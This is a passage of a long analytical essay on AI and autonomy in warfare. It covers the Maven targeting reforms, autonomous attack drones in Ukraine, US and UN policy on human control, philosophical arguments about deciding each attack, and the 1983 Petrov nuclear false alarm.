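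Central Command has changed how it checks targets since Minab. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, describes dozens of modifications to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Staff also follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. However, Maven cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases, so an old label can remain there even after the software has flagged it.

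More flags would not have saved the school if commanders were willing to bypass them. A stronger rule would keep any target with out-of-date information off the strike list until a named analyst had looked at a recent image of it. A commander might still need an exception for an urgent threat, but could hardly claim one for a building that had been in the database for more than ten years. The rule would mean fewer strikes on the first day, when surprise matters most, and some real military targets would escape.

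*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) also argues that after grave harm to civilians, the military should have to pause, submit to an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. A complete pause during a war could endanger soldiers who depend on air support, so a pause limited to targets from the same source would be easier to defend. The case for a prompt audit is stronger. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command shared what investigators had learned about Minab with only a handful of officers, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

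## Drones that attack without a person's approval in Ukraine

The commanders who ordered the strike on Minab could have checked the school again before they attacked, but a drone pilot in Ukraine may be unable to recheck a target because both armies jam the radio link between pilots and their drones. A pilot can approve an attack only if the drone's video reaches the pilot and the pilot's answer reaches the drone.

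### How jamming breaks approval

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually carrying explosives, that a pilot steers into a target while watching its camera feed. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 think-tank report based on dozens of interviews, describes how pilots lose these drones. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses the link just before the drone arrives. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and Ukraine's jammers interfere with its own drones. Hills and buildings also block the signal.

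An ordinary FPV drone that loses its link to the pilot will probably miss or crash and leave the target unharmed. This protects anyone the pilot would have spared, but it also lets an enemy protect a tank by switching on a jammer.

Pilots can keep control of a drone despite jamming if a fibre-optic cable replaces the radio link, and Russia has invested heavily in such drones. But the Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to $2,500, while a radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. A module that lets a drone finish its approach alone costs $50 to $100, according to CSIS. Armies therefore have a financial reason to automate the approach even if they would rather keep the pilot connected.

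### Choosing a target or choosing an area

With the VGI-9, a common Ukrainian guidance system, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and locks onto it. The software then steers the drone into the target, though the pilot can make small corrections while the link holds. The pilot still makes the final decision about that particular vehicle.

That decision also comes shortly before the strike. According to CSIS, such software recognises targets in combat at an average distance of 1 kilometre. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres per hour, a drone that locks on at that distance hits the target 36 seconds later. If the only jammer is a portable one near the target, the pilot loses contact for only the last 11 seconds.

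Under pre-authorisation, a drone needs no link to an operator during its flight. A person chooses an area and perhaps a kind of object, and the drone searches the area and attacks whatever its software recognises as a target. The last human decision is the launch, which may come many minutes before the strike, and nobody decides to attack the particular truck or soldier. Engineers decided what counts as a truck even earlier, when they trained the software.

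It can be hard to tell from a description whether a person approves a drone's attacks. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones against targets inside Russia in about three months up to September 2026, mostly with "AI guidance and targeting". That phrase could describe drones whose pilots confirm what the software has found, or drones that attack without a person's approval. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until recently armies had used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had chosen the target.

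### Hit rates with and without automatic guidance

The available hit rates are estimates by people who fly or make the drones, not measurements from a controlled comparison. CSIS's interviewees said automatic guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, each successful strike takes an average of five to ten drones without automatic guidance and fewer than two with it. CSIS counts a strike as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius", so a successful strike may damage a tank without destroying it.

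The benefit also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS puts the success rate of highly skilled pilots at 30–50% without automatic guidance, so guidance might raise the best pilots' rate from 50% to 70%.

An average hit rate of 70–80% for drones with automatic guidance looks optimistic. RBC-Ukraine reports that all of the first ten launches hit their targets in one unit's trials of a guidance module, but a pilot in Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade said that only about half of the brigade's first 20 combat strikes succeeded. If the true rate were 70%, 20 launches would produce ten or fewer hits only about 5% of the time. The brigade may still have been learning to use the module or may have faced harder conditions. Automatic guidance very probably helps, since a pilot who has lost the link to the drone cannot steer it at all.

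These numbers are for drones that finish an attack on a target a pilot has chosen, so they don't measure how well a drone chooses its own targets.

### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test in which drones had found and killed Russian soldiers by themselves, according to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026). He said ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. There they switched to "Terminator mode" and searched for targets without any link to a person. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Pilots then flew other drones over the area and found that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

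There is little evidence about the test. *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist he was not at the test and that a Ukrainian unit ran it. Nobody filmed the strikes, and the Ukrainian defence ministry did not comment. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence for the deaths. The date is also unclear. He said the test took place about two years earlier, which would be mid-2024, but he also said it took place during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023.

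Some such test probably happened, since the drone maker has little reason to invent a breach of his own country's rules. But he has a commercial interest in the technology, and he said he would love to operate without the restriction. The deaths were inferred from what the pilots saw afterwards. Artillery or a piloted drone could have hit the same soldiers, and only pictures from just before the test could rule that out.

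The test was not an obvious success either. If one drone hit each victim, seven of the ten had no reported hits. Nobody has published how many targets were in the area, so an academic mentioned in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* goes too far in concluding that the test must have shown the military value of keeping humans in the loop. Still, Kokhanovskyy said that Ukraine never used the method more widely.

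### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

A Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 is better documented. A drone exploded near a gas station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which also draws on the New York Times investigation, reports that operators had sent the drone to that gas station. The drone's software, trained to recognise propane tanks, was meant to pick the exact target on the final approach. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached a tank.

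Ukrainian investigators had reasons to think no pilot was involved. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. They carried small Nvidia computers. The data on one was unencrypted, so experts could read the stored images of the terrain and the code listing the kinds of targets to attack.

Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article, although reporters photographed the computers in two other drones. The evidence also comes largely from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are not neutral. If they are right that the drone had no antenna, nobody could have sent it approval for the final approach. The claim that the software was choosing a tank, rather than flying to a stored position, depends on the experts having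 read the code correctly.

The reported failure was in navigation; the software did not mistake three people for propane tanks. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building, or turned away after seeing people nearby. But the human operators' decision to attack a gas station in a city also did much to cause the deaths, and a drone that worked perfectly could have killed more people by igniting the propane.

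*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) uses the Zaporizhzhia attack to argue for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It says that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and that they would be hard to prosecute under international criminal law, which requires intent tied to a specific attack. The quoted description fits the Bakhmut test better. In Zaporizhzhia, the Russian operators selected a particular gas station as well as a category, and anyone who sends explosives there can foresee that people may die. Responsibility is harder to assign when a drone roams an area that nobody has looked at.

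More such attacks are likely. The computers cost a few hundred dollars, and Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that they are available on resale markets even though Nvidia does not sell them in Russia. Ukraine is also testing systems that choose targets independently in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Nobody has reported deaths from them. Ukraine's defence ministry still requires a person to verify a target in the final stage, but officials have talked with defence companies about loosening this rule.

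### What American policy requires

The main American policy on such weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack. The directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The drones at Bakhmut fit this definition, but a drone that locks on to a target chosen by its pilot does not.

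The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgement at launch by choosing the area, time and kind of target, so a weapon that works by pre-authorisation may comply. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), a person keeps the final decision to engage in current American concepts of operation. This is an operational choice that the directive allows the military to change.

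The directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons rather than banning them. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and officials of the same rank must approve it again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that the weapon can keep its attacks within set limits of time and place, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it can't. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need. Weapons that attack only what an operator has selected are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against sudden attacks.

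The 2012 version also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft from selecting new targets by itself if the aircraft lost its link, such as through jamming.

An August 2026 article in Small Wars Journal still described the 2023 text as the policy. The article calls for a Pentagon memorandum saying more clearly when humans may be out of the loop, because "appropriate" is especially vague where jamming is heavy. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, Tan (2026) also sees a problem with the definitions, since people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

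### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, whose model Claude the American military uses, sought a firmer limit than the directive provides. It wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

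The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's October report, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

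The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The worry is reasonable, because a commander needs to know that a supplier will not change a system during a war. But it applies to any company that can update its software, including one that asks for no limits.

A victory for Anthropic would do little to keep people in control of drones like those in Ukraine. These drones run small vision models on cheap computers, and CSIS found that Ukrainian companies often build such models from open-source software. A supplier's refusal matters more for large systems that few companies can provide, such as those that help staff find targets.

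### The chance to call off an attack

Automatic guidance on the final approach brings a large military benefit while giving up little human control. Letting the drone choose its target also allows attacks where no radio link can reach, and lets a few people launch many drones. That matters to Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants machines to replace its soldiers in direct combat. But the evidence that drones choose targets well is much weaker than the evidence that they can steer into a target a pilot has chosen.

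Deciding to attack earlier also leaves more time for the scene to change. If people wander close to a target at random, on average once an hour, the chance that at least one arrives within *t* minutes of the decision is 1 − e^(−*t*/60). This chance is about 1% for a lock-on 36 seconds before impact and 15% for a launch ten minutes before. On an empty stretch of the front where somebody passes only once a day on average, the ten-minute risk is 0.7%. The risk can therefore depend as much on where an army uses a drone as on whether a pilot stays connected.

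A pilot would not prevent all of those deaths, because CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds and the video is often poor. Still, an FPV pilot with a working link can see the target directly, which Lavender's reviewers could not. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators face pressure to defer to AI. His criticism applies better to officers working through a computer's list than to a pilot who finds the target on the video.

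Even when kept away from civilians, drones that attack without a person's approval can kill soldiers who are trying to surrender. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who saw only drones on the battlefield and met Ukrainian soldiers only when he surrendered. The law of war forbids attacking someone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A pilot who sees raised hands on the video may call off the attack, but a drone that attacks every person it recognises will continue. This is a practical reason, separate from moral objections to letting machines kill, to limit such drones to attacking equipment, preferably with nobody inside. Interceptors that hunt other drones are the easiest to justify, because a mistaken attack usually destroys only a machine.

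Small Wars Journal warns that a drone without a link to its operator also sends back no video to show whether an attack was lawful. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read a drone's data only because its makers had not encrypted it, but Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it. An army can send a piloted drone to inspect the area afterwards, as the unit near Bakhmut reportedly did. The pilot can count the dead, but may not be able to tell whether any of them were trying to surrender.

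## The proposed rule that a person must decide every attack

Many governments want a treaty on weapons that choose their own targets, as the drones near Bakhmut reportedly did. The simplest proposal is that a person must decide every attack. But few of its supporters mean this literally, and the text governments agreed on in September 2026 would let a machine make the last decision in many attacks.

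### What campaigners and the Red Cross want

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that in 2013 demanded such control over every individual attack. According to Article 36 (2016), this requires technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, and a user who has accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the setting. A person must also be able to judge and act in time, and be accountable for the result.

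In the law of war, an attack can be a single shot or an operation involving many. A commander who sends thirty drones against a column of tanks may be making one attack, and he can control it without approving each strike. The rule therefore lets him authorise the strikes in advance, provided the attack is small enough for him to know roughly what the drones will hit. If "one attack" could cover everything a weapon does in a province for a month, the rule would require almost nothing.

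The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants firmer limits. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles. A tank is much less likely to change its use than a bus, which is a military objective only while it carries troops. A drone sent to destroy the bus might arrive after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

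The ban would protect enemy soldiers as well as civilians. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces would adopt such weapons and that criminals would acquire them. Its draft forbids any autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines defines those mines in almost exactly the same way.

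Under this proposal, a machine could shoot down an incoming missile without anyone's approval, but it could not pick out a soldier to kill. An inspector could check compliance fairly easily, because it is easier to establish what a weapon aims at than how well its user understood the situation. But the rule would do little to protect a tank's crew, since a drone could still target the tank and kill the people inside.

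### What was left after three years of drafting

Diplomats have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on the elements of a possible agreement.

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS never proposed that a person approve each attack. Its draft *Rolling text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It asked states to limit the attacks a weapon may carry out alone by kind of target, area, duration and number. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly by itself, and either people should be able to deactivate it in time or it should disable itself. These measures amount to a fairly strict form of pre-authorisation. Article 36 (2025) wanted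 an earlier version refined but supported its structure of prohibitions combined with a duty to keep control.

Much of this disappeared in the final week of talks. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), published in the Korean news magazine 한겨레21, compares the June draft with the adopted report. The report no longer limits the number of attacks or requires a person's approval before a weapon substantially changes its targets or mission. It also omits a ban, which the ICRC had called essential, on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.

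Israel objected to that ban because, in its view, the law requires only a reasonable estimate of the expected harm, based on the information available before an attack. The United States called the ban redundant, since another paragraph already required lawful use. A redundant ban would do no harm, so the Americans presumably feared that this one would require more than existing law.

The experts also dropped the requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel complained that some of these terms were unclear, and Türkiye argued that nobody can expect absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan replied that it had not asked for absolute predictability. Pakistan had the stronger argument, because a standard can require a tested error rate without requiring perfection.

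A dispute arose when "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgement", because Portugal and Pakistan feared that the new phrase might allow control without a human. Pakistan had earlier explained that judgement means deciding questions such as whether a target is lawful, while control is the power to act on that decision by starting, changing or stopping an attack.

The adopted text still has some value for supporters of a treaty. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), it affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. The text also defines an autonomous weapon by what the weapon is "capable of", as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains. Under that definition, a Patriot battery would seem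 to count as an autonomous weapon even while its crew approves every shot, because its automatic mode can fire without their approval.

Governments disagree about what the text requires. Türkiye said at the September session that the text does not demand constant direct human control or rule out functions that a person has authorised in advance, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. Russia goes further, accepting that human control matters but wanting each state to decide what form it takes, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If each state defined the rule for itself, the rule would not restrain any of them.

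Human Rights Watch counts 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Of these, 70 belong to the convention, a majority of its members. Austria has been among the most outspoken supporters. Russia, the United States and Türkiye oppose binding rules or have worked to weaken them. Britain and China welcomed the September text, and neither called for a binding treaty in that session.

The members met in November 2026 to decide what to do next. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed a plan at the start of the week to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal had been weakened to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus,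 an instrument", which commits nobody to binding rules.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames American and Russian opposition for the result. According to Løvold, both countries spent the week weakening the text, and Russia made the final refusals. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and renewed its call for binding rules.

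Supporters could now negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster bombs. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties, and several European countries near Russia have recently left the mine treaty. A treaty made this way might discourage other countries from using autonomous weapons, but it would not bind the states that blocked the current proposal.

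### Who answers for a wrongful death

The most influential argument for the rule concerns responsibility. The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out its core in *Killer Robots* (2007). Extended to support the rule, it runs as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. If an autonomous weapon chooses a wrong target, neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine can fairly answer for the death.
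3. If a person decides each attack, that person can fairly answer for it.
4. Therefore, a person must decide each attack.

Sparrow thinks that armies owe it even to their enemies to make sure someone is responsible for each killing, because killing people when nobody is responsible treats their lives as worth too little. He then considers who could be blamed. The programmer may have warned the army of the weapon's limits and cannot foresee its every choice. The commander sent the weapon but did not pick the target. Blaming the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for his officers to control him fully but understands too little to be blamed.

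Sparrow's demand that somebody answer for every death seems too strong, since it would rule out ordinary weapons. A shell with a hidden flaw can hit a house without anyone being at fault. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare the makers of autonomous weapons to engineers, whom nobody blames if a bridge built to a demanding standard fails in freak conditions. Sparrow's defenders can reply that somebody still has to answer for the standard and for accepting the remaining risk. That is reasonable, but the person who accepts the risk does not have to be the one who decides each attack.

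Many lawyers reject the claim that nobody can answer for an autonomous weapon's mistakes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that a commander who decides to use such a weapon is accountable for that decision. The experts' draft of December 2025 likewise stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Sparrow can reply that a legal rule may assign blame unfairly and turn the commander into another moral crumple zone.

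Whether it is fair to blame the commander depends largely on what he could have foreseen. If he sends a drone that attacks every person it sees into a village, he can expect it to kill villagers. If he sends a well-tested drone against a tank depot and it hits a passing ambulance because of a flaw that no test had revealed, he could not have foreseen that. This leaves a narrow responsibility gap, which widens as weapons become less predictable. Governments that hold the commander answerable should therefore want a requirement of predictability, so its removal from the September text is hard to defend.

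A person who decides each attack often cannot answer for it, as the cases of nominal approval show. An officer who approved a Lavender target in 20 seconds knew little about the man. A treaty could fix this by requiring enough information and time for a real decision. But a commander who sets narrow limits on place, time and targets with the same care can also answer for what follows. Accountability therefore requires a person to make a careful decision before an attack, but it does not follow that this must be the last decision.

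### Whether somebody must consider each killing

Another argument starts from what the attacker owes the person killed. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that nobody may delegate the authority to kill to an automatic process. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, raised a similar objection at the United Nations. The argument has three premises:

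1. Killing people shows respect for their worth only if a person has considered whether there is sufficient reason to kill them.
2. A machine cannot consider this in the way that respect requires.
3. When a machine chooses the target, no person has considered it either.
4. Therefore, a person must decide each attack that may kill someone.

The usual objection is that most victims of war get no such consideration. A gunner fires at coordinates and knows nothing about the people there, and a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. Defenders of the rule can reply that somebody chose the gunner's target and judged that the people there, as a group, were worth attacking. They can add that most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, so the comparison with mines may count against autonomous weapons.

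The reply about mines is weaker than it looks, because governments banned them mainly for killing and maiming civilians long after wars had ended. The reply about the gunner is better, but if considering a group is enough, a commander who sets careful limits for a drone may also have shown the required respect.

The claim that machines cannot consider reasons was easier to make in 2012, before language models could set out the case for and against a strike at length. Asaro's supporters could respond that setting out arguments is different from understanding what a death means, and that a machine has nothing to lose by being wrong. Philosophers may not settle this soon, but the answer makes little difference for cheap attack drones, whose software only recognises shapes.

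Even when a machine chooses the target, the person who set the weapon's limits may have thought hard about whom it would encounter, so it may be wrong to claim that no person has considered the killing. The ICRC disagrees in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which warns that users will probably not know whom or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

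Both can be right, depending on how broad the limits are. In September, the chair of the Geneva talks distinguished between a particular formation that military staff have chosen and a category within which the weapon finds its own targets. Staff who choose a particular column of tanks can look at it and ask who is nearby, while those who choose "tanks" in general have not considered any particular crew. Respect therefore seems compatible with letting a drone decide which tank in the column to hit, but not with sending it to search a whole district. Respect provides no reason to require approval before an interceptor destroys an uncrewed drone.

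### The soldier who holds fire

The law of war generally allows a soldier to shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep or running away. In an essay on the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell recalled an enemy who ran along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire, partly because of the trousers. A man in that state looked to him like a fellow human being and not like a fascist. The international lawyer Yuval Shany is among those who value this capacity to hold fire even when the rules allow a shot. Their argument has this form:

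1. The law of war permits some killings that it would be better not to carry out.
2. People sometimes hold back in such cases, whereas machines will not.
3. The restraint that people add is worth more than the wrongful killing they add.
4. Therefore, a person must decide each attack.

A commander might object that an enemy soldier who is spared may kill people the next day. This sometimes happens, but not always. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recalls a girl of about five or six who circled his sniper team in Afghanistan with some goats while reporting the team's position to the Taliban. He thinks the law would have allowed the team to shoot her, but nobody suggested it, and the team withdrew.

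Engineers could also program restraint, for example by forbidding a weapon to fire at anyone who looks like a child. Such rules would help, but they cover only situations that somebody thought of beforehand, and no engineer would have written a rule about trousers. A weapon that never targets people would not need rules about when to spare them, which is another advantage of the ICRC's proposal.

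The most serious objection is that people also kill when they should not. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who has worked on ethical rules for military robots, cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Defenders of mercy can reply that soldiers sometimes refuse criminal orders, whereas a machine may carry out a massacre as readily as a lawful attack.

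Nobody has counted how many people soldiers have spared out of mercy and how many they have killed out of rage, and acts of mercy are especially hard to count because nobody dies. The balance probably varies with the job. An infantryman who can see a person's face has more occasion for both mercy and rage than an officer approving coordinates. Mercy is therefore a weak argument for requiring a person to decide every attack, including attacks on missiles and radars.

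### If machines killed fewer civilians

Arkin makes the strongest case against the rule in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argues that a robot need not protect itself, so it can wait for greater certainty before firing. He adds that it has no fear or anger and need not distort new information to fit prior expectations, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done. If attacks approved by people would kill ten civilians in some campaign, and the same attacks by autonomous weapons would kill six, requiring a person's approval would result in four more civilian deaths.

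Riesen (2022), in *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that weapons that reliably operate within the law would spare soldiers the psychological and moral harm of killing. He also suggests that armies that no longer risk their own soldiers could use less lethal force. Russia told the other governments in Geneva that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce the harm their use does.

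Arkin was describing what robots might achieve. The evidence from Ukraine does not yet support him, because it is mostly about machines steering into targets that pilots have chosen. His comparison also assumes that the number of attacks stays the same. As with targeting software, a lower error rate would not help civilians if the army carried out many more attacks.

The supposition could still come true for some weapons, and it is a good test of the three arguments. If the number of attacks stays the same and the machine kills fewer civilians, the argument from responsibility becomes a much weaker reason for requiring approval. It would be strange to let ten people die instead of six so that there is someone to blame. The argument still supports keeping records, investigating deaths and making a named commander answer for using the weapon.

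The argument from mercy remains somewhat stronger. Orwell spared an enemy soldier, and a count of civilian deaths would not reflect that. An army that saves four civilians by using machines might also kill twenty enemy soldiers whom people would have spared. But this argument weighs lives against lives, so it would fail if using machines saved enough civilians.

The argument from respect still holds in principle, because if it is wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill, a lower death toll does not make it right. However, the rule is hard to justify to the four civilians who would die because of it. They were never the intended targets, so nobody would have considered whether to kill each of them, with or without the rule. Their claim to stay alive seems stronger than an enemy soldier's claim that a person should consider whether to kill him.

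Respect is therefore a good reason to require a person's decision unless many lives clearly depend on leaving the person out. Nobody has yet shown that leaving the person out saves any lives when weapons target people, but in missile defence the faster response alone may save many.

### Control without a final button

Some philosophers have tried to define meaningful control without assuming that a person must approve each act. The leading account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people can be responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise. They require instead that the act came from a process that was the person's own and that would have responded to good reasons.

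Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a barracks became a school, a system that tracks the commander's reasons would hold fire. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

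Neither condition requires a person to press a button. Tracking depends on how the system would behave if the facts were different, and engineers can build in much of that behavior beforehand. Tracing depends on a person's understanding, which may come months before the act. Auto GCAS seems to meet both conditions, because it does what pilots would want in a dive, and its designers and users know its limits. The guard who presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light turns green doesn't help to meet either condition.

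Under this theory, a weapon can fail the tracking condition even if it always attacks the right targets in tests. The Korean magazine mentioned above gives the example of a weapon trained to recognise fighters with rifles, which might learn to attack anyone holding something long and thin, such as an umbrella or a crutch. It would then be responding to a shape, whereas the commander's reason for attacking is that the person is a fighter.

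The theory's main weakness is that it does not specify whose reasons count or how closely the system must follow them. A commander may want a fast advance while the law requires caution, and an engineer cannot build for both without deciding which comes first. A general could also claim that almost any weapon tracks his reasons well enough. The two conditions help explain why control failed, but a soldier could not easily apply them as a rule.

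Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules that would be easier to apply. The mission, the place and the way the weapon works would determine how much human control the law requires for each use. Their levels of control are adapted from Sharkey. At the highest level, a person selects the target and initiates the attack. At the second, a person chooses among targets that a program suggests. At the third, a person must approve the attack, and at the fourth, a person can only veto it. At the lowest level, the weapon attacks without human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the stricter levels the default and let governments agree on exceptions.

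A warship facing incoming missiles on the open sea could then operate with a human veto, whereas a drone over a village would need a person to select each target. The phrase "context-appropriate" in the experts' draft also allowed control to vary with the situation, but it left each army to judge what was appropriate. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, governments would settle this in advance, so an army could not lower the standard during a war. However, someone would have to keep the list of exceptions up to date, and states are unlikely to agree on a list when they cannot agree on the word "negotiate".

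In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) defends weapons that act without a person's control at the time of the attack. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients decide what treatment they would want if they could no longer choose. A commander would write an "advance control directive" that records what a weapon may do and under which conditions, after more thought than anyone could give during a fast battle. This careful form of pre-authorisation answers much of the argument from responsibility, because the commander has time to think and a document to answer for.

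But a commander, unlike a patient, decides about other people who have not consented. Directives also go out of date. A patient's family can tell a doctor that he changed his mind, but no one can call off a drone with no radio link if a family has moved into the building it is about to attack. A treaty that allowed such directives would therefore have to set how long each one lasts and how many attacks it covers.

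## Keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons with people

If one of Devitt's advance directives went out of date, a drone might kill a family. The Soviet Union set up something like an advance directive for its nuclear missiles, and a mistake in it could have killed hundreds of millions of people. Nuclear weapons are probably the strongest case for requiring a person's approval, and governments that disagree about drones mostly accept this principle for nuclear weapons. But during the false alarms of the Cold War, the people responsible for catching the machines' errors were sometimes slow or relied on luck.

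### Petrov and the five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a klaxon went off in a Soviet bunker near Moscow. A satellite had reported an American missile launch, and it then reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had to judge whether the warning was genuine.

The alarm was false. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite mistook sunlight for the glow of rocket exhaust. It was watching the missile fields in Montana at a shallow angle, and at that time of year the sun lined up with both, so high clouds could reflect sunlight towards the satellite. As more clouds caught the light, the computer counted more launches.

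Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because he believed the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. The radar readings were weak evidence at first, because real missiles would have taken some minutes to come into view.

Petrov had no launch button. Staff in his bunker checked the satellites' warnings for the main early-warning centre, so he had to decide what to report. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. Keating describes him as choosing not to alert them, but the computer may have done so automatically, since Petrov's later account suggests that they were calling him for more information.

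The popular claim that Petrov saved the world is probably too strong. At least three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm before anyone acted on it. The Soviet Union also planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory, so a warning could at most have led to a preliminary order to prepare the missiles. Forden and colleagues are less sure what launch arrangements applied that night. In any case, Petrov could not know what his superiors would do if he confirmed the attack.

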